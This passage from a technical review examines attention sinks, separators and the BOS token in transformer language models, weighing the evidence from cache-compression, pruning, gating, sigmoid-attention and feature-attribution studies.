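If delimiters summarise the text before them, a model should still work after losing access to most of the other tokens. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct without retraining it. A language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it can attend to them later. The researchers kept only the cache entries for the first three tokens, the nearest 256 tokens, and all separators, such as commas, full stops and newlines.

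They compared this with two alternatives that use about as much memory. The method of Xiao and colleagues uses the memory to keep more nearby tokens, and the other alternative keeps every fourth token instead of the separators. They tested on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and on MMLU with five.

| Tokens kept besides the first three | Cache kept on GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
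|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| Separators and the nearest 256 | 47% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| The nearest 380 | 48% | about 71% | 63.4% |
| Every fourth token and the nearest 256 | 49% | 72.7% | 62.9% |

On GSM8K, separators were much more useful than the same number of other tokens, while on MMLU the advantage was between one and two points. Increasing the types of separator from two to four raised GSM8K accuracy from 70.7 to 76.7 percent, although the share of the cache in use grew only from 36.4 to 37.9 percent.

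Chen and colleagues conclude that the model compresses each segment of text into the separator that ends it. They got the idea from attention maps that show separators receiving a lot of attention, but idle heads would produce the same maps. The cache experiment is better evidence, though it has a similar weakness. Some heads may use a nearby comma as their default, and without it their attention would go to other tokens and add unwanted content to their output. The first three tokens were always available, but a head that normally defaults to commas may not switch to those tokens smoothly. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by keeping the separators' keys and replacing their values with averages over many texts.

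The experiment also provides little evidence about what the separators might store. Most GSM8K problems are a few sentences long, so the current problem usually fits within the nearest 256 tokens. The separators further back belong mainly to the worked examples, which can help by showing the form of a solution even if the model retains none of their facts.

Chen and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to find it. Their method succeeded in most cases and the method of Xiao and colleagues failed. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that separators store the sentence. However, the versions of their models in this test had full attention in some layers. In the Llama version, later tokens could read the hidden sentence directly in the first two and last two layers.

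A model can learn to rely on separators when it is trained with limited access to other tokens. Chen and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters from scratch under the same restriction and tested them on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. The ordinary model got 33.3 percent right. A model that could attend only to the first tokens and the nearest 64 got 26.7 percent, and one that could also attend to separators got 29.0 percent. With separators and the nearest 128 tokens, the score was 33.2 percent. Separators were the most direct route for distant information in these models, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models use them the same way.

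### Adding separators to the input

In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) added a made-up marker after every sentence in the worked examples and the question. The models then also used the marker in their answers. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the marker. DROP is a reading test that often requires combining facts from several sentences, and MATH contains competition math problems.

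| Test | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 38.1 → 50.6 | 46.4 → 53.2 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 75.1 → 79.1 |
| GSM8K | 73.9 → 81.7 | 75.5 → 78.0 | 90.1 → 92.0 | 95.0 → 95.3 |
| MMLU | 64.4 → 70.0 | 62.9 → 67.3 | 86.6 → 86.4 | 74.0 → 74.8 |
| MATH | 53.3 → 54.3 | 32.6 → 32.3 | 73.0 → 75.8 | 89.4 → 90.6 |

Every added token gives the model another position at which to compute, so the gains might have nothing to do with sentences. To check this, the researchers put the same number of markers in random places, which helped a little, but much less than putting them at sentence boundaries. Markers at fixed intervals worked best when they were 32 to 64 tokens apart, which is close to the usual sentence length in these tests, and did harm when they were 4 or 8 tokens apart. In a comparison of marker types, artificial markers helped on all three tests, while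 extra full stops and newlines had mixed effects.

These controls show that the position of a marker matters, but not why. The marker may store a summary of the sentence, or it may signal the end of the sentence to other heads. Liu and colleagues found that the last token of a sentence attends more to the markers than to ordinary punctuation, which fits both explanations. They did not change the markers' internal vectors, and they leave causal tests to future work.

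Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SepSeq*, attribute a similar effect entirely to redirected attention. They gave nine models long lists of numbers and replaced the usual delimiter with a newline after every 16 numbers, so the input did not get longer. Average accuracy on ten tasks rose from 51.6 to 69.9 percent. Accuracy rose from 42.7 to 76.7 percent for counting the ones in a list of zeros and ones, and from 38.8 to 86.6 percent for finding the position of the last 1. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got worse.

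They found that newlines attract more attention than the usual delimiters and that attention to earlier segments falls. Their proof attributes the fall to the softmax denominator, which grows when a newline has a high score. But a larger denominator lowers all other weights by the same factor, including those in the current segment. Suppose there are ten numbers on each side of a delimiter, and all 21 tokens score 0. Each gets a weight of 0.048. If a newline with a score of 3 replaces the delimiter, every number's weight falls to 0.025. The newline weakens the head's output but doesn't shift it towards the current segment. Such a shift must have another cause, such as changes in the numbers' own vectors in deeper layers.

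The newlines may also make the task easier. If a 1 is fifth on the fourth line, the model can calculate that it is number 53 (3 × 16 + 5). This would fit the large gain on finding positions, and it requires neither storage at the newline nor a sink. So the accuracy gains are not evidence that newlines carry information about the numbers before them.

### Sinks as tags

A sink can also affect later layers if its value vector is the same in every text. Only tokens that attend to the sink receive this vector, so it can act as a tag. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) calls this "catch, tag, and release". The sink catches the attention of some tokens, the head adds the same tag to each of them, and a later layer uses the tag to distinguish them from other tokens.

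They demonstrate it with a hand-built model of two attention layers, which must average the numbers that follow a [SEP] token. For the input 8, 2, [SEP], 3, 5, 7, the answer is 5. Each token's vector has one entry for the number and one for the tag. Setting the strength of the tag to 100 gives:

| Token | Vector at the start | Attends to | Vector after the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (8, −1) | itself | (8, 0) |
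| 2 | (2, −1) | 8 and itself | (2, 0) |
| [SEP] | (0, −100) | itself | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (3, −1) | [SEP] | (3, 99) |
| 5 | (5, −1) | [SEP] | (5, 99) |
| 7 | (7, −1) | [SEP] | (7, 99) |

In the second layer, the final token compares its tag with every other token's tag. The score is 99 × 99 for tagged tokens and 0 for the rest, so the head divides its attention equally among 3, 5 and 7 and outputs their average. The [SEP] token supplies a constant and stores none of the numbers, while the causal mask determines which tokens receive that constant. Attention to [SEP] therefore contributes to the result without following the two-step route through the comma.

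Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes these weights and proves that they solve the task. Other weights might work too, so the theorem doesn't establish that averaging requires this mechanism, although the paper describes it as proof of this.

In Phi-3 Medium, a trained language model from Microsoft, a head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs formed clusters according to which sink each token attended to. Similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. We would expect these clusters if the sinks tagged tokens, but they also separate earlier tokens from later ones, which the model can distinguish in other ways. Showing that the tags matter would require removing them and finding that a later head no longer picks out the right tokens.

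Zhang and colleagues compared ways of compressing the model by half. Two common methods removed some attention sinks, while a third kept them. The compressed models did about equally well on MMLU without examples, but the one that kept its sinks improved more when the prompt included up to five examples. They argue that tags help the model tell the examples apart. But compression changes much more than the sinks, so this is weak evidence for their claim.

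A tag is useful only if some tokens lack it or have a different one. If every token attends to BOS to the same degree, they all receive the same tag. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply their theory to sinks later in the text and accept the earlier explanations for the first token.

The abstract of a revised version, *Attention Sinks*, adds that tags contain meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. The evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. A tag that never changed could not indicate truth by itself, so either the sink's vector varies with the statement or tokens attend to different sinks for different statements. If the vector varies, the punctuation mark has gathered information, as on the two-step route. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

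### What the first token can hold

In a causal model, the first token attends only to itself in every layer, so it can't gather information from later tokens. The BOS vector therefore contains nothing about the text, and the vector of an ordinary first word can at most identify that word. Heads can still use BOS as a constant for counting, because the information is then in the attention weight BOS receives. BERT has no causal mask, so its [CLS] token can gather information from the whole input even though it comes first.

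*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) examined the first token in vision-language models, which turn an image into tokens and process them together with text. As expected, the first token's vector was almost the same for every input. In the Qwen models, the marker that opens the chat takes the place of BOS, and its vector is equally constant.

The researchers then changed the mask in one layer so that the first token could attend to the whole prompt, leaving the other tokens' masks and the model's weights unchanged. To find out what information the first token now held, they compared its vector with the average vector of each of 500 prompts. At the best layer, the closest match was the token's own prompt in 68 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 97 percent for Qwen3-VL 8B, compared with 0.2 percent by chance.

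The change also improved the models' answers. With the same instruction to reason step by step, Qwen3-VL 8B's average accuracy on four image tests rose from 77.3 to 78.6 percent. On four text tests, Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 56.2 to 60.9 percent. The researchers used a separate tenth of the data to choose the best layer for each model and test.

These gains may arise because later tokens can now read a summary of the prompt at the first position, or because they attend less to that position and more to the rest of the prompt. The first token's share of attention fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL but by only 2 in Llama. Since Llama gained more, redirected attention is an unlikely explanation for that model, but Zhu and colleagues did not separate the two effects. Giving the first token its new value vectors in later layers while keeping its original keys could separate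 them. The result shows that the first position can carry information about the prompt if the mask lets it attend to later tokens, but it is not evidence that ordinary causal models use the position that way.

The order of image and text also matters because of the causal mask. The table shows what information two separators, one between the image and the question and one at the end, could gather in a strictly causal model.

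| Order | Separator in the middle | Separator at the end |
|---|---|---|
| BOS, image, question | The image | Both |
| BOS, question, image | The question | Both |

Under a causal mask, BOS can't gather information from the image or the question, whichever comes first. Image tokens can attend to the question only if it precedes them, which lets the model emphasise the parts of the image that matter for the answer. Otherwise, their vectors are the same whatever the question is. Zhu and colleagues put the image first in their prompts and did not test the other order. Their modified mask lets the first token gather information from both the image and the question in either order, although the vectors it reads would still depend on the order.

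### Delimiters that may be both

The evidence suggests that delimiters in the middle of a text carry information, while a fixed first token serves as a default target for attention. The evidence for delimiters is strongest for commas that carry sentiment, and much weaker for other delimiters and other kinds of information.

Two full stops in the same text can play different roles. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations at the first full stop or newline are so much larger than the other values in its vector that heads in the middle layers can get very little information about the text from it. That token is probably a default attention target, while later full stops, which lack these extreme values, could carry information about the text.

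One comma can also have different roles for different heads. A head whose OV circuit preserves the sentiment direction can read sentiment from the comma, while a head whose OV circuit discards that direction could use the comma as a default. Defaults usually have short value vectors, so the vector's length is a clue to the comma's role. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects false statements from the attention that sinks receive. The classifier relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors, which suggests that some sinks carry information. But a long value vector can also be the same across inputs, and the model itself may not use the signal that helps the classifier.

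Researchers could test whether a delimiter carries information for a particular head by swapping the delimiter's value vectors between two texts while keeping the attention weights fixed. The head's output should change to match the other text if the delimiter carries information, and should barely change if the delimiter is a default target. Fesser and colleagues ran a similar test with swaps between images, and their results suggested that the contribution was constant across images.

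## Removing the token or changing the softmax

Researchers have tested two predictions of the idea that heads attend to BOS because they need somewhere to put attention they can't use. The first is that removing BOS from a model that relies on it should make the model worse. The second is that the sink should disappear, with no harm to the model, if the heads have another way to output nothing.

### Removing BOS after training

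In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, varying how BOS appeared in the training text and which earlier tokens each token could attend to. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into chunks (2,048 tokens here), so a chunk often starts mid-document. The table shows the results of testing the trained models with and without BOS. The cutoff for a sink is again an average weight of 0.3.

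| BOS in the training text | Test input | Heads with a sink | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text alone | 65% | 2.70 |
| First in every chunk | BOS and text | 91% | 2.69 |
| First in every chunk | Text alone | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| First in every document | BOS and text | 83% | 2.67 |
| First in every document | Text alone | 50% | 2.68 |

An error of 2.69 is about as bad as guessing among 15 equally likely tokens, and an error of 7.56 is like guessing among 1,900. The second model therefore almost stops working without BOS. The first model never had BOS and predicts text as well as the second does with it.

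The second model saw BOS at the start of every chunk, so it could learn to recognise its default by the token alone, and it doesn't treat an ordinary word in first place as a default. The model trained without BOS had to rely on the first position itself, which it can identify through the causal mask, so any word there can serve as the default. The third model probably learned both methods. In its training, tokens could attend only to their own document, and a chunk that began mid-document started with an ordinary token. Removing BOS raised its error by only 0.01. The restriction on attention doesn't explain this, because a model with a similar restriction but with BOS first in every chunk collapsed like the second one when BOS was removed, with an error of 7.78.

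The collapse of the second model doesn't prove that losing the sink caused the damage, because text without BOS was also unlike anything in its training. Mistral 7B v0.3 nearly loses its sink at the first position without BOS, but in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng and colleagues found that its error fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. In Llama 3.1 8B, which keeps most of its sinks, the error rose from 2.66 to 2.79. These texts had at most 64 tokens, and a missing default might do more harm in longer ones. A cleaner test would leave BOS in the input, so that the text resembles the training data, and block attention to it one head at a time.

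Models can become just as dependent on a default target added by design. Gu and colleagues trained some models with a learned sink token in front of the text and others with an extra learned key and value in every head. Removing these additions after training made the models much worse, and the first position did not become a sink in their place.

### Keeping the first tokens in a stream

An early demonstration of this dependence came from work on chatbots that run for days. Such a chatbot can't store the keys and values of everything it has read, so Xiao and colleagues tried keeping only those of the most recent tokens. On a text of 20,000 tokens, the prediction error rose sharply once the first tokens dropped out of the window.

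Suppose a head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention. Removing that token makes softmax multiply every other weight by ten, so a head that had little effect now writes ten times as much from the other tokens to the residual stream.

Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought the error back to about its normal level. Replacing those four tokens with newlines worked about as well, so the model needed tokens in the first positions that its heads could use as defaults, not the original opening text.

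### Cutting the heads that attend to BOS

If a head mostly attends to BOS because it has nothing to contribute, we should be able to remove the head and leave the token in place. Sok and colleagues ranked heads by their average attention to BOS, then zeroed the output weights of the highest-ranked ones. They left the first and last layers alone and did no further training. The table shows the results of removing 12.5 percent of the heads. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

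| Model | Eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 7.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 17.3 → 19.9 |

The multiple-choice scores hardly changed, but Qwen3 lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K math problems. Removing a quarter of the heads in Llama lowered its multiple-choice average to 63.1 percent and raised its perplexity to 20.6.

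The way the researchers chose the heads may explain the contrast. They measured attention to BOS on MMLU questions at the first step of the answer. A head that is idle there may be active during a long calculation, much as the code head in Llama 2 is idle on Wikipedia text. Small errors also have more chances to add up when a model writes out several steps. Ranking the heads by their attention on GSM8K would help distinguish these explanations. If the first is right, models pruned by that ranking should lose much less accuracy on math.

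Attention to BOS is still a useful sign that a head can be removed with little harm. A common alternative, Wanda-SP, ranks parts of the model by the size of their weights and inputs. When Sok and colleagues pruned the same share of Llama with Wanda-SP and with their own method, GSM8K accuracy fell to 15.0 percent with Wanda-SP, compared with 44.5 percent with theirs. But Wanda-SP raised perplexity less, to 8.5, so the heads that attend to BOS evidently help predict ordinary text.

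Pruning these heads can't show why they attend to BOS. Removing a head stops it from both writing unwanted output and mixing tokens, so the no-op and over-mixing theories both predict that the removal will do little harm to the model.

### Four other ways to switch off a head

Researchers have also changed the attention formula so that a head can output almost nothing without needing a special token as a default target. In the formulas below, sⱼ is the attention score of token j, and the sums include only real tokens.

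```
softmax:         weight(j) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)
added constant:  weight(j) = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sₘ))
learned sink:    weight(j) = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sₘ))
sigmoid:         weight(j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sⱼ))
gate:            output    = g × (ordinary softmax output),  g = sigmoid(W_g x)
```

*Attention Is Off By One* (Miller, 2023) proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator. With this change, every weight approaches zero if all the scores become very negative together, which can't happen with ordinary softmax. The ratios between the weights are the same as in ordinary softmax. The change is mathematically equivalent to adding an imaginary BOS token whose score is always 0 and whose value vector is zero. The post is an opinion piece without experiments. Miller was mainly concerned about extremely large activations, which make models hard to compress and which Miller blamed on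 softmax.

GPT-OSS uses the learned sink, with a separate b for each head. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the model includes b in the softmax, then discards the sink's share without scaling up the other weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists Miller's post and the streaming paper among its references.

Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. A gate keeps the softmax and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the query position. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this form and a finer one with a separate gate for each coordinate of the output.

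We can compare these methods using the pronoun head introduced at the start, which looks for a woman's name among ten tokens. There is no BOS token. A name now scores 2 and any other token scores −6, so the gap is still 8 points.

| Method | Total weight on the ten tokens, no name | Weight on the name, one name |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.00 | 0.997 |
| Added constant | 0.024 | 0.88 |
| Learned sink | 0.024 | 0.88 |
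| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 0.88 |
| Gate, closed at 0.02 or open at 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

With an added constant, for example, each irrelevant token contributes exp(−6), or about 0.0025, to the sum. The ten tokens together get 0.025 / 1.025 of the weight, or about 0.024. The row for the learned sink uses the original scores of 0 and 8, with b at 6. It gives the same weights as the added constant because adding 6 to every score, including the imaginary token's, does not change the weights. With a learned sink, the head therefore does not need to push its scores below zero.

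The methods behave differently in long texts. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens and no name, the total weight rises to 0.71 with an added constant and to about 2.5 with sigmoid, so a head that was off with ten tokens is no longer off. A gate doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

But a gate can't respond to the scores that the head computes, because it depends only on the word "she" and whatever earlier layers have added to that word's vector. Unless an earlier layer has detected that the text contains no name, the gate stays open and the head outputs an average of irrelevant words. The other three methods respond directly to a missing match. A gate is better suited to switching the head off at words that never need a name, such as "under".

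### Effects on sinks and quality

Experiments with sigmoid attention give the clearest evidence that the sum-to-one rule contributes to sinks. Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters and found sinks at the first position in 18 percent of heads with softmax and 0.4 percent with sigmoid. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that the weights again added up to one, the share rose to 30 percent. The three models performed almost equally well, with errors of 3.73, 3.70 and 3.74.

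Sigmoid weights have no fixed total, so the researchers had to divide them by their sum to measure the sinks. The result therefore concerns how a head distributes its weight, whatever the total. The models without sinks also had no massive activations.

At about a billion parameters, sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2.5 percent but raised the error slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. One pair of models is not enough to tell whether this difference would grow with model size.

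Qiu and colleagues tested gates at a larger scale, training models with 15 billion parameters that use about 2.5 billion for each token. On average, the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention in the ordinary model and 4.8 percent in the gated one. In one layer, the gate reduced this share from 83 to 4 percent. After 400 billion training tokens, the gated model had a perplexity of 5.76, compared with 6.03 for the ordinary model, and an MMLU accuracy of 60.8 percent, compared with 58.8 percent.

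The gate's roughly 200 million extra parameters don't explain the gains. Using the same number of parameters for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95 and didn't improve MMLU. A gate with one number per head added only 1.6 million parameters and still reached a perplexity of 5.79.

Another of the researchers' variants suggests that the model's improvement did not come mainly from losing its sinks. This variant adds a term to the head's output instead of multiplying the output by a gate, so it has no simple way to turn a head off, yet it lowered perplexity to 5.82, more than three quarters of the full improvement. Qiu and colleagues credit two effects of the gate. It can shut off a head's output, and it puts a non-linear step between two matrices, W_V and W_O, that would otherwise act as one, which lets the head compute more complicated functions.

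Gated models also trained more reliably. In one test at a high learning rate, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained well with a gate, but training failed completely without one. At an ordinary learning rate and with 3.5 trillion training tokens, gating raised the MMLU score modestly, from 59.1 to 59.6 percent.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS still has sinks at BOS, despite its learned sink. They come and go from layer to layer, possibly because half of the layers can attend only to nearby tokens and often can't reach BOS. The researchers hypothesize that the model also uses BOS to add a constant to its vectors, which the learned sink can't do because it has no value vector. The small models of Gu and colleagues are evidence against a general need for such a constant. Their extra key had a value of zero, so it couldn't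 add a constant either, yet it took over the sink completely. But that key could give each query a different score, while the learned sink's score b is the same for every query, so GPT-OSS may still use BOS for queries that need a stronger default.

### Training methods that strengthen the sink

Peng and colleagues tried two ways of encouraging sinks in models of about 1.4 billion parameters. If sinks were merely a symptom of a badly designed softmax, encouraging them should make the models worse.

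One method, Force-sink Masking, reserves 16 coordinates for the first token, which makes massive activations unnecessary. The other leaves the model unchanged but stops training it to predict a word from BOS. That prediction is always the same guess about how texts begin, and the researchers argue that learning it interferes with using BOS as a default.

They compared both methods with an ordinary model and a gated one, adding parameters elsewhere in the models without a gate to compensate for its absence. Scores are average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. The results at 20 billion tokens are for the lowest of three learning rates.

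| Model | Heads with a sink, 20 billion tokens | Score | Heads with a sink, 100 billion tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54% | 52.3 | 86% | 61.6 |
| Gated | 0.5% | 54.6 | 2% | 61.6 |
| Reserved coordinates | 71% | 54.6 | 93% | 61.1 |
| No prediction from BOS | 51% | 53.9 | 72% | 61.2 |

After 20 billion tokens, reserving coordinates for the sink helped as much as adding a gate that nearly eliminated the sink, at all three learning rates. With either change, the model can turn attention off early in training, whereas the ordinary model first has to learn how.

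Peng and colleagues' own results don't support their further claim that a higher share of sinks consistently goes with better performance. The gated model is one exception. Another is the ordinary model, which scored highest (54.0) at the learning rate where it had the fewest sinks (33 percent of heads).

By 100 billion tokens, the advantage had disappeared. The differences from the ordinary model were below half a point in the final version and changed sign between the last few saved versions, although Peng and colleagues write that their methods still consistently beat it. Reserving 32 coordinates instead of 16 gave 61.9, also within that range. All three alternatives beat the ordinary model by one to two points on LAMBADA, the last-word test. With one training run per method, we can't tell whether such small differences would persist.

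### Whether models need the token

The 100-billion-token results are good evidence that a model needs a switch more than it needs sinks, because models with sinks in 2, 86 and 93 percent of their heads scored within half a point of one another. The BOS token seems even less important. Peng and colleagues also trained ordinary models with and without BOS on the same amount of text. On six tests, the same five plus LAMBADA, the models averaged 58.1 with BOS and 58.2 without it.

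No replacement has matched softmax with a sink in every respect, so the evidence is incomplete. Sigmoid attention had a slightly higher error in the larger model, and GPT-OSS still placed some attention on BOS despite its learned sink. We also can't tell from these replacements whether heads switch off to prevent unwanted output or excessive mixing, because closing a gate prevents both.

Gates also can't replace every use of BOS. A head that counts matches by comparing them with BOS needs a fixed reference inside the softmax, and a gate that depends only on the query can't provide one. Sigmoid attention doesn't need this reference because its total weight grows with the number of matches. If language models count this way, a few heads in gated models should keep attending to a constant token even when their gates are open. This could be tested on the 2 percent of heads that still had sinks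 in the gated model.

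## What goes wrong when a head is read as a content-matching rule

A gate or a learned sink lets a head switch off, but most descriptions of heads cover only what a head does when it is on. These content-based descriptions are short and easy to test on new text, and they work well for some heads. Most of their problems can be fixed, though the fixes make the descriptions longer.

### The content-based reading at its best

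Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) turn this reading into explicit rules in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. In one example, when the current token is "speaks" and a Canadian city came earlier, the head makes "English" more likely. A rule can refer to features as well as to particular words. The researchers find these features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

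One study tested whether content-matching rules predict when the output of a head in GPT-2 small contains a given feature. For one feature in the first layer, a single rule explained most of the behaviour: "If" came earlier and the current token was "then". For most features, about 100 rules gave a good description. Features in later layers needed more rules and still fitted less well. The test was lenient, because it compared each feature's strongest activations with cases where the feature was absent. It left out weak activations, where a head's threshold would matter.

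A content-matching rule describes some heads better than others. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), some heads attend, on average, as if only the types of the two tokens and how often they occur together mattered. A list of word pairs describes such a head well, but it can't describe an induction head, whose target depends on an earlier pattern in the text.

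Matches alone were not enough to explain even simple features. One feature activates at the end of a web address, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. When they inserted one to four copies of such distracting words, or distractors, into other texts, the features they studied weakened with each copy. They report the share of features with a distractor as over a fourth, over a third and a majority in different parts of the paper, so the exact share is unclear, but such features are evidently common.

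A good content-based rule has to specify which tokens match, what the head writes, and which other tokens can draw attention away from the matches. BOS is the most important of these other tokens, and researchers often remove it before they look at the rest.

### Renormalised weights hide whether the head was active

Sinks make attention maps hard to read, so researchers often drop BOS and rescale the remaining weights to add up to one. Vig and Belinkov did this with GPT-2's first token. The table shows a hypothetical head with two content tokens in two prompts.

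| | BOS | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total on content | Shares after dropping BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.90 | 75% and 25% |
| Prompt B | 0.95 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 75% and 25% |

After rescaling, the two prompts look the same. But if the value vectors are the same in both, the content tokens contribute 18 times as much to the output in prompt A as in prompt B (0.90 / 0.05). The content tokens' scores can also be identical in both prompts. Raising only the BOS score by 5.1 turns the first row into the second, so the difference need not reflect how well the content tokens match.

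Rescaling also distorts averages. Suppose a head is active at 10 of 100 query positions, where it puts 0.90 of its weight on content and 95 percent of that goes to names. At the other 90 positions it puts 0.05 on content, and only 10 percent of that goes to names. If we add up the actual weights, names receive 67 percent of all the weight on content. If we rescale each row before averaging, each nearly idle position counts as much as an active one, so names receive only 18.5 percent and the head hardly looks like a name head.

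We can still describe a head by the content it matches if we include the default and the threshold. For the hypothetical head, we could report the total weight on content alongside the 75 and 25 percent, and say how high a content token must score before the head turns on. The threshold may vary with the query, as it does for head 1.4 in the docstring model, so "attends to BOS if nothing matches" can be too simple.

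Even a head known for matching content can have a default target built into its weights. Head 9.6 in GPT-2 small copies names. After a sentence about Jerry and Mary, it helps the model complete "Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry". In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the head's weight matrices into perpendicular directions, ordered by strength. One direction separates names from actions such as "went", and another responds to names in general. The strongest responds to the first token of the text, whatever it is, so describing 9.6 as a name head leaves out its strongest direction. Other heads have a similar direction.

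Ignoring BOS can be harmless when a task depends only on proportions. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer models to decide whether a string of 0s, 1s and 2s has more 1s than 0s. They compared only the attention weights on the digits, reasoning that BOS occurs once in every string and so contributes a constant. Its contribution isn't quite constant, because the weight on BOS falls as the string gets longer, but an experiment supports ignoring it. When they removed all attention except that on 0s and 1s, every head's output still distinguished the two kinds of string almost perfectly, as long as neither digit got more than ten times the weight of the other.

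### What a head reads at a token

"Attends to the word 'a'" was a poor description of the Haiku 3.5 head that seemed to respond to information about Zambia stored at that word. How often this matters depends on how much of a token's vector still concerns the token itself. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated this for BERT from gradients, which measure how strongly each input word affects each internal vector. A word's influence on its own vector fell from layer to layer but usually remained larger than any other single word's. Naming the word is therefore a reasonable first guess, although the other words combined can have more influence.

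A better description explains the attention score by features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with a method they call QK attributions. A sparse autoencoder first rewrites the vectors at the query and at the attended token:

```
x_query = Σₘ aₘ fₘ + bias + error
x_key   = Σₙ bₙ fₙ + bias + error

score   = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_QK fₙ)  +  all terms with a bias or an error
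```

Each f is a feature's direction, a and b are the features' strengths, and W_QK combines the query and key matrices. The score is a product of two sums, so it splits exactly into one term for each pair of features, plus the terms in the second part. Researchers can then sort the terms by size to see which pairs produced the score.

Given a text about visiting Aunt Sally that later breaks off at "Aunt", Claude Haiku 3.5 continues with "Sally". An earlier study traced this answer to the first "Sally" but could not explain why heads attended there. QK attributions suggested two preferences, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side in 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead.

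In a multiple-choice question, part of the attention score came from the constant bias on the query side combined with a "correct answer" feature at one of the options. These heads therefore give correct answers a higher score at any query, and other query features increase it further when the text requires a choice. A rule of the form "query of type X attends to key of type Y" cannot represent the part of the score that, like GPT-2's bonus for the first position, depends only on the attended token.

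But explaining a token's score is not enough to explain its weight, which also depends on how high BOS and the other tokens score, as in the pronoun example. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method produces terms, including negative ones, for every position, but researchers have to find the important competitors by hand.

One remedy would be to explain the difference between a token's score and the BOS score, since softmax depends only on score differences. Because the BOS key is fixed, the terms for BOS would show which query features turn the head off by directing its attention to BOS.

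Other limits are harder to remove. The Haiku analysis left out position, although position should matter when two aunts appear in one text. Some of the explanation also ends up in the error terms, which have no interpretation. In the multiple-choice example, the researchers could not find out how the model had recognised the correct answer because of these terms.

It's also unclear whether a short list of feature pairs can reproduce whole attention patterns. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to train such a list directly, where each entry pairs one query feature with one key feature. They struggled to match a model's patterns closely while keeping few pairs active, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the list reproduced. They present these as early results and suspect that attention needs more complicated features than single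 directions.

### Different attention maps for the same algorithm

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a transformer can solve bracket tasks with very different attention maps, including one that spreads attention evenly over all tokens. A neat map, such as that of the stack-like head in Ebrahimi and colleagues' bracket models, is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm behind it.

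A matched pair of brackets should have no effect on later predictions. In a two-layer model whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth, the contributions of the two brackets in a pair must therefore cancel. Apart from some technical conditions, this is necessary and sufficient for correct predictions at any length. Take the input "([]" after a start token. The start token contributes a vector s, the round bracket a, the opening square bracket b, and the closing one −b. Attention spread evenly over the four tokens gives (s + a) / 4. The square brackets have canceled, so a feed-forward network can work out from the remaining a that the next closing bracket must be round. The attention map doesn't show which bracket is still open, because all four weights are equal.

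The start token receives no more attention than any other token on that map, yet this solution fails without it. With even attention, no positional encodings and no start token, "(" and "((" would produce the same averages, so the model couldn't tell how many brackets were open. Someone who measured the start token's importance by its attention weight would miss this dependence.

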